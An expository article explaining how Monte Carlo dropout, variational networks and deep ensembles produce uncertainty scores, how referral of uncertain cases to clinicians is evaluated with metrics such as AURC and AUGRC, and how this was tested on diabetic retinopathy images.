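# Bayesian neural network uncertainty for medical referral and cautious control

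## How dropout and variational networks produce an uncertainty score

A neural network computes its output from a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights, which training tunes until the outputs match labelled examples. A Bayesian neural network keeps a probability distribution over the weights instead of one fixed value for each. Software can then draw many sets of weights from the distribution, run the same input through each set, and use the spread of the answers as a measure of uncertainty. Researchers have used such scores to decide, case by case, whether a machine should act on its own output. A screening program for eye disease can pass an unclear photograph to a clinician, a robot can slow down, and an automated car can request a takeover, in which the human driver assumes control. Medical papers mostly use the term "referral" for handing a case to a human, while other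 papers use "deferral", "rejection" or "abstention".

Exact Bayesian calculation is infeasible for networks of practical size, so the common methods approximate it in different ways, except for one that avoids it.

### What a single softmax probability leaves out

An ordinary classifier ends in a softmax, a formula that turns raw scores into probabilities that add up to one. For an input $x$, a class $k$ and weights $\theta$,

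$$p(y=k\mid x,\theta)=\frac{e^{f_k(x,\theta)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x,\theta)}}$$

where $f_k$ is the network's raw score for class $k$. The probability of the chosen class is the softmax confidence. Everything on the right-hand side depends on one $\theta$, the set of weights at which training happened to stop. Other sets may fit the training images about as well and still give different scores for a new image. Suppose the score for "diseased" exceeds the score for "healthy" by 4, so that the softmax gives 0.98. An equally good set of weights might have put the difference at −1, which gives 0.27, and nothing about the number 0.98 hints at this.

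*Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) illustrates the same problem with an idealised two-class network. Far from the training data, the fitted curve is so high that the softmax returns a probability of 1, even though the range of plausible curves there is wide. *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection* (Leibig, Allken and colleagues, 2017) reports the same pattern in a toy problem with two input dimensions. The ordinary softmax output stayed near 0 or 1 except in a narrow strip along the class boundary, while predictions varied widely across sampled networks wherever a different boundary could have passed.

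Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, separate aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the observations, from epistemic uncertainty, which concerns the model and which enough data would remove. A blurred photograph or a disease on the border between two grades creates aleatoric uncertainty. An ordinary classifier can learn to give lower softmax confidence for such inputs, as *Evaluating Scalable Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Robust Computer Vision* (2019) points out, but its output does not account for uncertainty in the weights.

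The Bayesian remedy is to average over weights. Write $\mathcal D$ for the training data and $\omega$ for a set of weights:

$$p(y\mid x,\mathcal D)=\int p(y\mid x,\omega)\,p(\omega\mid\mathcal D)\,d\omega$$

The term $p(\omega\mid\mathcal D)$ is the posterior, the probability of each set of weights given the data and a prior assumption about which weights are likely. Nobody can compute the integral exactly.

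### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout was originally a way to reduce overfitting. During training, it switches off random units of the network for each example so that the network cannot depend too heavily on any one of them. Engineers normally turn dropout off once training ends. Gal and Ghahramani proposed leaving it on when the trained network makes predictions, a method called Monte Carlo dropout because it estimates by random sampling.

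1. Train the network with dropout in the usual way. Leibig and colleagues, who wanted to detect diabetic retinopathy (damage to the retina caused by diabetes), used a dropout probability of 0.2 after each convolutional layer.
2. Keep dropout on when the new image arrives.
3. Run the image through the network $T$ times, with a fresh random choice of switched-off units in each pass. Leibig and colleagues used $T=100$.
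4. Average the $T$ probabilities. The average is the prediction.
5. Measure how far the $T$ probabilities spread. The spread is the uncertainty score.

Dropout sets random columns of the learned weight matrices to zero, which defines a crude probability distribution over the weights. Gal and Ghahramani showed that the standard dropout objective (prediction loss plus a penalty on large weights) matches, for suitable constants, the objective for bringing this distribution close to the exact posterior of a deep Gaussian process, a model that places probabilities directly on functions. On this view, anyone who has trained a network with dropout already has an approximate posterior and only has to sample from it. Not having to retrain the network explains much of the method's popularity in applied work.

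In their example with handwritten digits, they rotated an image of a 1 in twelve steps and ran 100 passes on each rotated image. The network labelled the first five images 1, the next two 5 and the last five 7. For the images in the middle, the raw scores of the competing digits overlapped across passes, and the softmax output for a single class varied over almost the whole range from 0 to 1, so a single pass could have returned "5" with a high probability.

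Researchers dispute how Bayesian this is. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, object that any sensible approximation to a posterior must depend on the training data, whereas practitioners often pick the dropout rate by hand. They find it more plausible to interpret dropout as an average over many networks that share weights. Gal and Ghahramani partly answer the objection with a regression task in which networks with dropout rates of 0.1 and 0.2 started with different spreads but ended training with almost the same one. But that was one dataset of about 200 points, and Leibig and colleagues chose their rate of 0.2 as a compromise between classification performance and usable uncertainty. It seems safest to use the score to rank cases and to be wary of its absolute size.

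Gal and Ghahramani reported that 10 passes give a reasonable estimate, though they used 1,000 to draw smooth figures. The error of the averaged prediction is roughly the standard deviation of the passes divided by $\sqrt T$, where $T$ is the number of passes. For an image whose passes have a standard deviation of 0.27, the error is about 0.09 with 10 passes and 0.03 with 100. Leibig and colleagues ran 100 passes in less than 200 milliseconds per image, a delay that is negligible in a clinic but long for a moving car.

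### Variational inference and deep ensembles

Variational inference picks a simple family of distributions over the weights and searches for the member closest to the exact posterior. (Dropout is formally a special case, but most studies reserve the name for methods that learn the spread of each weight.) In the version by Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, every weight has a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. Each training step draws random noise $\epsilon$, sets the weight to $\mu+\sigma\epsilon$, computes the usual gradient and adjusts both $\mu$ and $\sigma$. The quantity to minimise is

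$$\mathrm{KL}\big[q(\omega)\,\|\,p(\omega)\big]-\mathbb E_{q(\omega)}\big[\log p(\mathcal D\mid\omega)\big]$$

where $q$ is the approximating distribution, $p(\omega)$ the prior, and KL the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another. The first term holds the weights near the prior and the second rewards fitting the data, so a weight that the data barely constrain can keep a wide spread. At test time the software draws $T$ sets of weights, and everything else goes as with dropout. The price is twice as many parameters. Gal and Ghahramani also complained of slow convergence, and on ten regression datasets their dropout networks reached a better log-likelihood than an older variational method from 2011 on all ten.

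A deep ensemble consists of several networks trained separately, and their disagreement serves as the measure of uncertainty. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommend five networks. Each starts from different random weights and sees the whole training set in a different order. In their tests, giving each network its own random resample of the data made results worse. The ensemble's prediction is the average of the members' probabilities. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, the error rate fell from 22.2% with one network to 19.1% with five and 18.7% with ten, so most of the gain came from the first five networks. Training computation and storage grow in proportion to the number of networks. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues call their method non-Bayesian, but later medical comparisons tend to list it with the approximate Bayesian methods. Jaskari, Sahlsten and colleagues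 (2022) do this in *Uncertainty-aware deep learning methods for robust diabetic retinopathy classification*, and also build ensembles of dropout and variational networks.

In *Uncertainty Quantification in Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, Laves, Ihler and Ortmaier (2019) compare dropout with a network they call "variational", although its weights are fixed. Its last layers predict a mean and a variance for the output, and the software uses these to sample answers. The spread of the answers comes from what the network has learned to predict for each input, not from varying the weights, so the comparison tells us little about variational inference in the sense of Blundell and colleagues.

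### Turning the passes into one number

Let $p_t$ be the probability of "diseased" in pass $t$ and $\bar p$ the average over $T$ passes. The predictive standard deviation is

$$\sigma_{\text{pred}}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(p_t-\bar p)^2}$$

(Leibig and colleagues print the factor $1/(T-1)$ outside the root. That must be a slip, since with 100 passes no image could then score above about 0.05, and they report values up to 0.27.)

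Predictive entropy measures the total uncertainty of the averaged prediction. With $\bar p_k$ for the average probability of class $k$,

$$H[\bar p]=-\sum_k \bar p_k\log_2\bar p_k$$

in bits. It is zero when the average puts everything on one class and highest when all classes are equally likely, which for two classes makes 1 bit. Mutual information subtracts the entropy that the single passes have on average:

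$$I=H[\bar p]-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}H[p_t]$$

Subtracting the average entropy of the sampled networks from the predictive entropy leaves the mutual information, which is the part of the entropy that comes from disagreement between the networks. This measure became popular in active learning, where software picks the examples most worth labelling. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011) looked for inputs on which the plausible parameters disagree most. The usual interpretation, as in *ConBatch-BAL* (2025), treats predictive entropy as total uncertainty, the average entropy as aleatoric uncertainty and mutual information as epistemic uncertainty. *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (2022) more cautiously calls disagreement a proxy for epistemic uncertainty. That seems right, because the sampled networks can only disagree in ways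 that the sampling method allows.

Three simple sets of passes show how the measures differ.

| Probability of "diseased" across passes | Average | Standard deviation | Predictive entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 in every pass | 0.5 | 0 | 1 bit | 0 |
| 0.05 in half, 0.95 in half | 0.5 | about 0.45 | 1 bit | about 0.71 bits |
| 0.95 in every pass | 0.95 | 0 | about 0.29 bits | 0 |

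In the split case each single pass has an entropy of 0.29 bits, which is $1-0.29=0.71$ bits below the predictive entropy. Predictive entropy is also 1 bit when every pass gives 0.5, but the two cases call for different responses. When every pass gives 0.5, all the sampled networks rate the image as ambiguous. It may be blurred, or the disease may be at its very onset, and more training images like it would not help much. A clinician could well be unsure too, so a sharper photograph or another test may help more than a second reader. *Galaxy Zoo* (2019), a study of galaxy images, describes the split passes as confident disagreement between possible models. They suggest that the training data did not determine how to classify such a case. More labelled examples could resolve the disagreement, and a specialist who has seen the condition before might find the image easy.

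Mutual information is not necessarily the best score for referral. If the averaged probabilities are about right, the network will be wrong on about half of the images to which it gives a probability of 0.5 in every pass, yet a rule that uses only mutual information or standard deviation would refer none of them. Entropy is high both for these images and for images on which the passes strongly disagree. Jaskari and colleagues report that three of the earlier retinal studies they review used entropy and one used mutual information. They also report that Leibig and colleagues tried both entropy and standard deviation and found that the two performed about equally well.

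The near-tie arises because the standard deviation of numbers between 0 and 1 with average $\bar p$ can hardly exceed $\sqrt{\bar p(1-\bar p)}$. A large spread is therefore possible only when the average is well away from 0 and 1, where the entropy is also high. The two measures can still rank individual images differently. Leibig and colleagues show one image with an average of 0.36 and a standard deviation of 0.14, which the network correctly labelled healthy, and another with an average of 0.68 and a standard deviation of 0.27, which it wrongly labelled diseased. The wrong answer has the higher standard deviation but the lower entropy, at 0.90 bits compared with 0.94 for the correct answer.

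### The threshold rule

Nearly every application then compares the score $u(x)$ with a threshold $\tau$. If $u(x)\le\tau$, the machine acts on its own answer; otherwise it refers the case, slows down or hands over control. Gal and Ghahramani already suggested passing uncertain inputs to a human, for example when sorting letters by zip code. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues state the rule in terms of confidence and fall back on a human or a simpler model when confidence is low. Of the two retinal images above, a program with a threshold of 0.2 on the standard deviation keeps the one it got right and refers the one it got wrong.

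For referral to work in general, errors must rank high in uncertainty. Only the order matters, so scores that are all far too small can still identify the right cases to refer. Laves and colleagues trained networks on 84,484 cross-sectional retinal scans and found that the mean uncertainty of misdiagnosed scans was 4.6 to 8.7 times that of correctly diagnosed ones, depending on the method (their abstract gives 8.1 as the upper figure). This is encouraging but limited evidence, since a few errors with very high uncertainty can raise the mean while other errors have low uncertainty. Researchers therefore usually plot accuracy on the retained cases, the ones the machine decides itself, against the share of cases referred.

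The threshold $\tau$ must also suit the data in use. Studies on stored images often avoid this problem by sorting the whole test set and referring, say, the most uncertain 10%. A clinic sees patients one at a time, so it has to fix $\tau$ beforehand. If a new camera then raises all the scores, clinicians will get too many referrals, and if the scores fall, some doubtful cases won't be referred.

Referring a fixed share of the most uncertain cases does not help when the uncertainty ranking fails to pick out the cases the network is likely to get wrong. Jaskari and colleagues trained a dropout network on American retinal photographs and measured its AUC, the area under the receiver-operating-characteristic curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation of two classes. On other American images, AUC on the retained cases rose from 0.957 with no referral to 0.973 with 30% referred and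 0.984 with 50%. On a set of Indian images, it fell from 0.952 to 0.927 and then 0.862 at the same referral rates, although some of that fall may reflect a changed mix of retained cases.

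## How the value of referral is measured

Suppose a network misclassifies 100 of 1,000 retinal photographs, and 60 of those errors are among the 200 photographs with the highest uncertainty. If clinicians take those 200, the network makes 40 errors on the remaining 800, so its accuracy rises from 90% to 95%. Most studies of referral on stored images report this kind of gain. The gain is easy to overinterpret, because clinicians care about all 1,000 patients and because factors other than good uncertainty scores can affect it.

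### Accuracy-rejection curves

An accuracy-rejection curve plots a network's accuracy on the retained cases against the share of cases referred. To draw one, a researcher sorts the test cases by uncertainty, sets aside the most uncertain, scores the network on the rest, and repeats this with larger shares set aside. In *A Systematic Comparison of Bayesian Deep Learning Robustness in Diabetic Retinopathy Tasks*, Filos, Farquhar and colleagues (2019) also plot AUC against the share referred. Accuracy alone can mislead on their test images because only 19.2% show sight-threatening disease, so a network that called every image healthy would be right on 80.8%.

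Two reference curves help in reading the result. Random referral removes errors and correct answers in the same proportion, so accuracy stays at 90% however many cases go to clinicians. Filos and colleagues included it as a control and got the expected flat line. Under a perfect ranking, every error has a higher uncertainty than every correct answer. With an error rate $r$ and a referral rate $q$ below $r$, accuracy on the retained cases is then

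$$\frac{1-r}{1-q}$$

and it stays at 100% once $q$ reaches $r$. In the example, a perfect ranking would give 94.7% after 50 referrals and 100% after 100. The network's own ranking lies in between. Its 200 referrals catch 60 errors, where random referral would catch about 20.

### Accuracy of the whole system

No clinician takes part in these simulations. The researcher simply leaves the referred cases out of the score. The accuracy of network and clinicians together is

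$$A_{\text{system}}=\phi\,A_{\text{retained}}+(1-\phi)\,A_{\text{clinician}}$$

where $\phi$ is the coverage and $A_{\text{clinician}}$ is the clinicians' accuracy on the referred cases. The network gets 760 of its 800 cases right. If clinicians are right on 95% of the other 200, they add 190, and the system reaches 95%. But the network found these photographs hard, and clinicians may find them hard too. If they get only 85% right, they add 170 and the system reaches 93%. Retained accuracy is 95% either way.

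On the 200 referred photographs, the network alone was right 140 times, or 70%. Referral therefore helps if clinicians get more than 70% of these photographs right, and the formula should use their accuracy on these photographs rather than their average accuracy on ordinary patients. Some of the gain doesn't depend on uncertainty, since referring a random fifth of the cases to clinicians who got 95% of them right would raise the system's accuracy from 90% to 91%.

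Retained accuracy can rise while the system's overall accuracy falls. Suppose the model makes 10 errors on the next 100 photographs in the ranking. Referring those photographs as well would raise retained accuracy to 95.7%. But clinicians with an accuracy of 85% would make 15 errors on them, so overall accuracy would drop from 93% to 92.5%.

### The area under the curve

Researchers who compare many methods usually want one number per method instead of a curve. They mostly start from the risk-coverage curve, which holds the same information as the accuracy-rejection curve in a different form. Risk here means the error rate on the retained cases:

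$$R(\tau)=\frac{\text{number of errors with }u(x)\le\tau}{\text{number of cases with }u(x)\le\tau}$$

The area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC, is the average of this error rate over all coverages. For $N$ test cases, *ShiftGuard* (2026) computes it as

$$\text{AURC}=\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N}R_k$$

where $R_k$ is the error rate among the $k$ most certain cases. Lower is better. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) offers a concrete reading: AURC estimates the error rate on retained cases for someone who picks the coverage uniformly at random.

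Even a perfect ranking has an AURC above zero, because some errors remain when the network keeps nearly every case. *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (2018) shows that this minimum is approximately $r+(1-r)\ln(1-r)$, where $r$ is the error rate, and subtracts it to get an "excess" AURC. For an error rate of 10%, the minimum is about 0.005. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a study of identifying molecules from mass spectra, also rescales the excess so that a perfect ranking scores 0 and random referral scores 1.

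The table gives these measures for the 1,000 photographs, assuming that errors are spread evenly within the 200 referred cases and within the 800 retained ones. Error-detection AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen error has higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct answer.

| | Random referral | The example network | Perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retained accuracy, 20% referred | 90% | 95% | 100% |
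| AURC | 0.100 | 0.055 | 0.005 |
| Rescaled excess AURC | 1 | 0.53 | 0 |
| Error-detection AUC | 0.5 | 0.72 | 1 |
| AUGRC (explained below) | 0.050 | 0.030 | 0.005 |

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) recommended AURC as the field's main measure in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), three of whom had worked on that paper, argued against AURC in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, saying that it gives far too much weight to confident errors. If the network's most certain case is an error, the error rate is 100% when it keeps one case, 50% when it keeps two, and so on, and AURC averages all of these rates. With 1,000 test cases, an error at the top of the ranking adds 0.0075 to AURC, which is about 11 times as much as an error halfway down adds and more than the whole AURC of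 a perfect ranking in the table.

They propose dividing the retained errors by all cases instead of by the retained cases. This "generalised risk" is the probability that a case is both wrong and retained, whereas the usual risk is the probability that a case is wrong given that the network has retained it. The area under the new curve is the AUGRC. An error at the top of the ranking now counts only twice as much as one in the middle. With $a$ for the network's accuracy and $D$ for the error-detection AUC,

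$$\text{AUGRC}=(1-D)\,a(1-a)+\tfrac12(1-a)^2$$

so the measure always improves when either accuracy or ranking improves and the other stays the same. The example's 0.030 means that, averaged over all referral rates, 3% of all patients get a wrong answer that nobody reviews.

Traub and colleagues compared 13 uncertainty scores on six datasets, and switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of them. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small everyday photographs, DeepGamblers classified more accurately than Monte Carlo dropout with predictive entropy and ranked its errors better, yet dropout scored better on AURC. This was because of a handful of DeepGamblers' 446 errors, which it made with high confidence on photographs that were ambiguous or mislabelled. This is a particular concern for medical data, where graders often disagree.

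The correction seems right for comparing methods in general. It matters less to a clinic that has already chosen a referral rate because, as Traub and colleagues accept, the error rate at a single point on the curve is still a valid measure. Both areas also average over referral rates that no clinic would consider, such as 95%. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) points out that a method can have a good area because it does well at coverages of 50–70% and still be worse at 80%, as happened in the paper's own dropout experiment.

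Small test sets make all of these measures noisier. In the example, the 95% figure is uncertain by about 1.5 points either way, even with 800 retained photographs. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) analyses how AURC estimates from finite samples differ from the true value. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026), which uses only 917 images, cites this as a reason to report AURC for each split of the data as well as for the pooled results.

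### Better accuracy mistaken for better uncertainty

A second network might err on only 50 of the 1,000 photographs but have useless uncertainty scores. Its retained accuracy would be 95% at every referral rate, the same as the first network reaches by referring 200 patients. The figures for 20% referral alone would not distinguish the two networks, so the comparison has to include accuracy without referral.

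Error-detection AUC can mislead in the opposite direction. A third network might make the first network's 100 errors plus 50 more, all on blurred photographs to which it gives the highest uncertainty. With the same 200 photographs referred, it makes the same 40 errors on the retained cases. Its overall accuracy is lower than the first network's, at 85%, but its error-detection AUC is higher, at 0.83 rather than 0.72, because the additional errors are easy to detect.

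Jaeger and colleagues found that this problem had distorted published comparisons. Methods such as dropout change the classifier, so different methods have different errors to detect. ConfidNet, for example, trains an additional network to estimate the probability that the classifier gives to the true class. Its developers had reported a better error-detection AUC than dropout on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. Jaeger and colleagues reproduced this result but found that the dropout networks made fewer errors. On CIFAR-100, dropout classified 75.5% of images correctly, compared with 73.3% for ConfidNet, and had a lower AURC (0.0670 compared with 0.0727).

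They also criticised researchers for testing error detection mostly on data like the training data, while justifying the work by the danger of unfamiliar data. Researchers who studied the detection of unfamiliar inputs, they added, scored methods on whether they recognised an outlier, even when the classifier handled it correctly. On a benchmark that covered several kinds of changed data, none of the published methods they tested consistently beat softmax confidence.

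Their softmax baselines included the version averaged over dropout passes, so this result does not count against dropout. Averaging over passes gave convolutional networks a lower AURC than a single pass on all six datasets when the test data came from the same source as the training data. On one of these, a set of tissue images, accuracy also rose from 94.0% to 95.2%, so the improvement there was not due only to better uncertainty estimates. Mutual information did worse than averaged confidence on all six.

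Rounding can also distort these measurements. Computers store softmax probabilities with limited precision, so very confident ones all round to exactly 1 and lose their order. For a large image model on CIFAR-10, Jaeger and colleagues measured an error-detection AUC of 0.949 at 64-bit precision and 0.859 at the usual 32 bits. A Bayesian method can thus appear to beat softmax confidence partly because of how the software stored the numbers. Ties also affect AURC, so *ShiftGuard* averages over random orderings of tied cases to make their order in the file irrelevant.

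### Changes in who remains

Referral also changes the mix of patients, so sensitivity, the share of diseased patients the network detects, can fall even as accuracy rises. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 patients have the disease and the network misses 50 of them, which gives a sensitivity of 75%. The other 50 errors are false alarms. If the 200 referred patients include 140 with the disease, 30 of whom the network had missed, then 60 diseased patients remain among the retained cases, and the network misses 20 of them. Sensitivity on the retained cases falls to 67%, although accuracy rises to 95% and the number of missed patients drops from 50 to 20.

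Sensitivity fell because referral mostly removed diseased patients whom the network would have detected, leaving fewer diseased patients in the denominator. The share of all 200 diseased patients whom the network misses and no one reviews dropped from 25% to 10%. *Not Just How Much, But Where* computes its rate of missed critical cases on retained cases only, so this rate is hard to interpret without the number of critical cases that remain.

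AUC has a similar problem, because it compares retained diseased patients with retained healthy ones. After the diseased patients with middling probabilities are referred, the confidently missed ones are a larger share of those left (a third instead of a quarter here), so AUC can fall even though every referral was sensible. *AUC-based Selective Classification* (2022) therefore treats choosing cases to maximise AUC as a separate problem.

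On the Indian photographs, referral lowered the AUC of one dropout network trained by Jaskari and colleagues but raised the weighted kappa of another, which graded the disease in five steps. Weighted kappa measures agreement with the graders, correcting for chance and penalising large disagreements more. On a scale up to 100, it rose from 83.0 to 91.2 with 30% referred and to 95.9 with 50%. The two networks were trained separately for different tasks, so the choice of metric may not explain the whole contrast. Kappa also depends on the mix of grades.

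### Thresholds fixed in advance

A clinic has to fix its threshold beforehand, so it refers 20% of patients only on average, even if its patients perfectly resemble those used to set the threshold. A clinic that sees 50 patients a day should expect 10 referrals on average, but 15 or more on about one day in 16.

Jaeger and colleagues tested a procedure that picks the threshold using validation data, a separate set of labelled cases. It keeps as many cases as possible while ensuring, with at least a set probability, that the error rate stays within a chosen limit. With a 15% limit on CIFAR-100, the guarantee held on new images of the same kind but began to fail as they corrupted the images more heavily.

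Papers that report an error rate at a fixed threshold should also report the coverage. In *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy*, Gaus, Charaja and Haeufle (2026) set a threshold for 80% coverage on clean recordings of human activities and then removed half of the frames. On one dataset, they report that gating reduced the error rate from 38.8% to 11.5%, but on the clean recordings even the most confident tenth of the predictions had an error rate of 19.9%. The 11.5% is hard to explain unless very few of the damaged recordings passed the threshold, yet mean uncertainty hardly changed when the frames were removed.

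### Choosing a threshold from costs

A curve shows which combinations of error rate and coverage are possible. Choosing among them requires a view of what errors and referrals cost. Gaus and colleagues pick the threshold that minimises, on validation data,

$$J(\tau)=C_{\text{err}}\,R(\tau)\,\phi(\tau)+C_{\text{ref}}\,\big(1-\phi(\tau)\big)$$

where $C_{\text{err}}$ is the cost of an error and $C_{\text{ref}}$ the cost of a referral. In the example, the cost per patient is $0.1\,C_{\text{err}}$ without referral and $0.04\,C_{\text{err}}+0.2\,C_{\text{ref}}$ with 200 patients referred. Referral is cheaper if an error costs more than 3.3 times as much as a referral, since 200 referrals remove 60 errors.

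The formula uses a fixed cost per referral and, as Gaus and colleagues acknowledge, leaves out failures after the handover. If clinicians have an error rate $e$ on the referred cases, the cost of a referral becomes $C_{\text{ref}}+e\,C_{\text{err}}$. If they are right on 95% of the 200 referred cases, they prevent a net 50 errors, so an error must cost more than 4 times as much as a referral for referral to be worthwhile. If they are right on 85%, they prevent a net 30 errors, and the threshold rises to 6.7 times.

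If the network's probabilities are correct, Chow's rule is enough to decide whether to refer each patient. As *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states it, the rule refers a patient when the probability of the most likely class is at most $1-c$, where $c$ is the cost of a referral as a fraction of the cost of an error. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through an example with two classes and $c=0.2$. The rule then refers every case with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8, and treats probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 the same.

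In medicine, missing a disease usually does more harm than a false alarm. Suppose a referral has a loss of 1, a false alarm 5 and a miss 50. For a patient with disease probability $p$, the expected loss is $50p$ for a healthy diagnosis and $5(1-p)$ for a diseased one, so referral has the lowest expected loss when $p$ is between 0.02 and 0.8. A patient with $p=0.05$ should therefore be referred, and one with $p=0.85$ should not. But predictive entropy is lower for the first patient (0.29 bits) than for the second (0.61 bits), so no rule that refers patients above an entropy threshold can reproduce these decisions.

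AURC has the same limitation when it counts all errors equally. *UtilityBench* (2026), a paper on language models, proves that two systems can have identical error rates at every coverage and still differ in cost. At these costs, the 40 retained errors are equivalent to 1,550 referrals if 30 of them are misses, and to 650 if 10 are. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) argues that people rarely know the costs and never know the exact probabilities. That is a fair objection to calculating a precise optimum, but a rough cost ratio is probably better than an arbitrary referral rate. In the activity recordings of Gaus and colleagues, the best threshold went from no referral to frequent referral as the assumed cost of an error rose from half a referral to 20 referrals.

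### Calibration and ranking

Chow's rule needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that among cases with a confidence of 0.8, 80% are correct. An accuracy-rejection curve only needs the confidences to rank the cases correctly. A network can have either property without the other. If it gave a confidence of 0.9 to all 1,000 photographs and was right on 900, it would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores would be useless for deciding whom to refer. Now suppose it gives 0.99 to the 800 retained photographs and 0.98 to the other 200, of which it gets only 70% right. A threshold between the two values correctly refers those 200, but Chow's rule with $c=0.1$ would refer none of them, because 0.98 is above $1-c=0.9$.

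Jaeger and colleagues conclude that referral doesn't require calibration, since a clinic can set the threshold on validation data to refer, say, 20% of patients. This works as long as nobody interprets the scores as probabilities. Rescaling the scores without changing their order leaves the risk-coverage curve unchanged, so the curve can't be used to detect a loss of calibration. *ShadowTransfer* (2026), which tests shadow detection in overhead images of unfamiliar places, replaced plain errors with a penalty that depends on the probability given to the correct answer. The area under the curve then worsened by 0.315 in the new places, compared with 0.136 when it counted only right and wrong answers. *ShiftGuard* reports calibration and ranking separately, but according to the Pap smear study, most papers still report only one.

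## Referral of retinal images tested on stored datasets

Diabetic retinopathy is a common test case for uncertainty-based referral. It is one of the leading causes of blindness among working-age people in rich countries, and early detection can prevent sight loss, so health services screen people with diabetes by photographing their retinas. Graders assign each photograph one of five grades: none (0), mild (1), moderate (2), severe (3) or proliferative (4), in which fragile new blood vessels grow. Most studies reduce these grades to two classes and use a network to detect either any disease (grade 1 or above) or moderate disease and worse (grade 2 or above). Researchers often call disease of grade 2 or above "referable" because it requires a specialist, which is separate from referring a patient because the network is unsure.

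Screening suits the second kind of referral. Most photographs show healthy eyes, so software that cleared the easy ones would save graders a lot of work. Doctors already pass hard cases to more experienced colleagues, and a second look can usually wait a day or two. Screening also has official targets. Leibig and colleagues quote the minimum standard of the NHS eye screening programme in the UK, which is 85% sensitivity and 80% specificity for sight-threatening disease. (Specificity is the share of healthy patients who test negative.) An older recommendation by the British Diabetic Association was 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity. In a population where 19.2% have sight-threatening disease, a program that just met the NHS standard would miss about 29 cases and raise about 162 false alarms per 1,000 patients.

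### The first large test

Leibig and colleagues introduced the simulated referral that later retinal studies copied. Their data came from a Kaggle machine-learning competition, with 35,126 photographs for training and 53,576 for testing. About 73% showed no disease. They initialized two networks with the weights of JFnet, a successful competition entry. JFnet had dropout only in its last layers, but the new networks had it after every convolutional layer. One learned to detect any disease and the other moderate disease or worse. They also tested both on Messidor, a collection of 1,200 photographs not used in training.

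The table gives the AUC on retained cases when the most uncertain images go to a clinician.

| Test images and task | Network | None referred | 20% referred | 30% referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle, any disease | Dropout throughout | 0.889 | 0.908 | 0.918 |
| Kaggle, moderate or worse | Dropout throughout | 0.927 | 0.947 | 0.956 |
| Messidor, any disease | Dropout throughout | 0.936 | 0.956 | 0.968 |
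| Messidor, moderate or worse | Dropout throughout | 0.955 | 0.973 | 0.978 |
| Kaggle, any disease | JFnet | 0.911 | 0.925 | 0.932 |
| Kaggle, moderate or worse | JFnet | 0.947 | 0.954 | 0.956 |

The Kaggle set has so many images that chance can't explain these gains, but they are modest. When the task was to detect any disease, referring 20% of the images raised accuracy from about 87% to at least 90%. Only about 13% of the answers were wrong, so referring the same share with a perfect ranking would have raised accuracy to 100%. The two accuracies imply that the referred images contained roughly 40% of all errors, and that the network had classified about three in four of the referred images correctly.

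In detecting any disease, JFnet without referral (0.911) did slightly better than the new network did after referring a fifth of its cases (0.908). JFnet had the advantage of using both eyes of each patient, while the new networks took one eye at a time. Still, a clinic would probably do better with JFnet because it is more accurate, even though referral improves it less.

On Messidor, the networks met both British standards with no referral. To meet them on Kaggle, they needed to refer between 0% and 30% of the images, depending on the standard, task and network. These comparisons somewhat favour the networks, because the standards apply to a whole screening programme and not only to the retained images.

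Leibig and colleagues also tested whether sampling was necessary. They switched dropout off, ran each image once and used the entropy of the softmax output as the uncertainty score. Referral then improved AUC less than with 100 dropout passes, and for detecting any disease, referring up to about 30% of the images did worse than random referral. They concluded that Bayesian methods were needed. However, they note in their methods section that the ordinary softmax output did work as a measure of uncertainty for the original JFnet. This weakens their conclusion, because it means the failure was specific to the new networks.

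A third method, a Gaussian process fitted to the features in the network's last hidden layer, did as well as dropout when no images were referred but worse at every referral rate. The better of two fitting algorithms had failed to converge, so this was a weak test of Gaussian processes.

### Which images the network found uncertain

The most uncertain images came mostly from the two grades on either side of the line between "healthy" and "diseased": grades 0 and 1 when the task was to find any disease, and grades 1 and 2 when it was to find moderate disease. At a lower uncertainty threshold that still referred less than a quarter of the images, the referred images had a mix of grades similar to that of the whole dataset. So the uncertainty score reflected more than closeness to the line, which is useful because errors also occur away from it.

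Leibig and colleagues then looked for signs that the network and doctors found the same patients ambiguous. Some patients had one eye labelled healthy and the other diseased. With a threshold of 0.2 on the standard deviation, these patients accounted for nearly 20% of the referred images but only about 8% of the retained ones, although the network never saw the other eye. This suggests that the network and doctors find the same patients ambiguous, but no doctor in the experiment had expressed any doubt. Patients with mismatched eyes may often have disease just severe enough to be labelled diseased. If so, the result largely repeats the finding about neighbouring grades.

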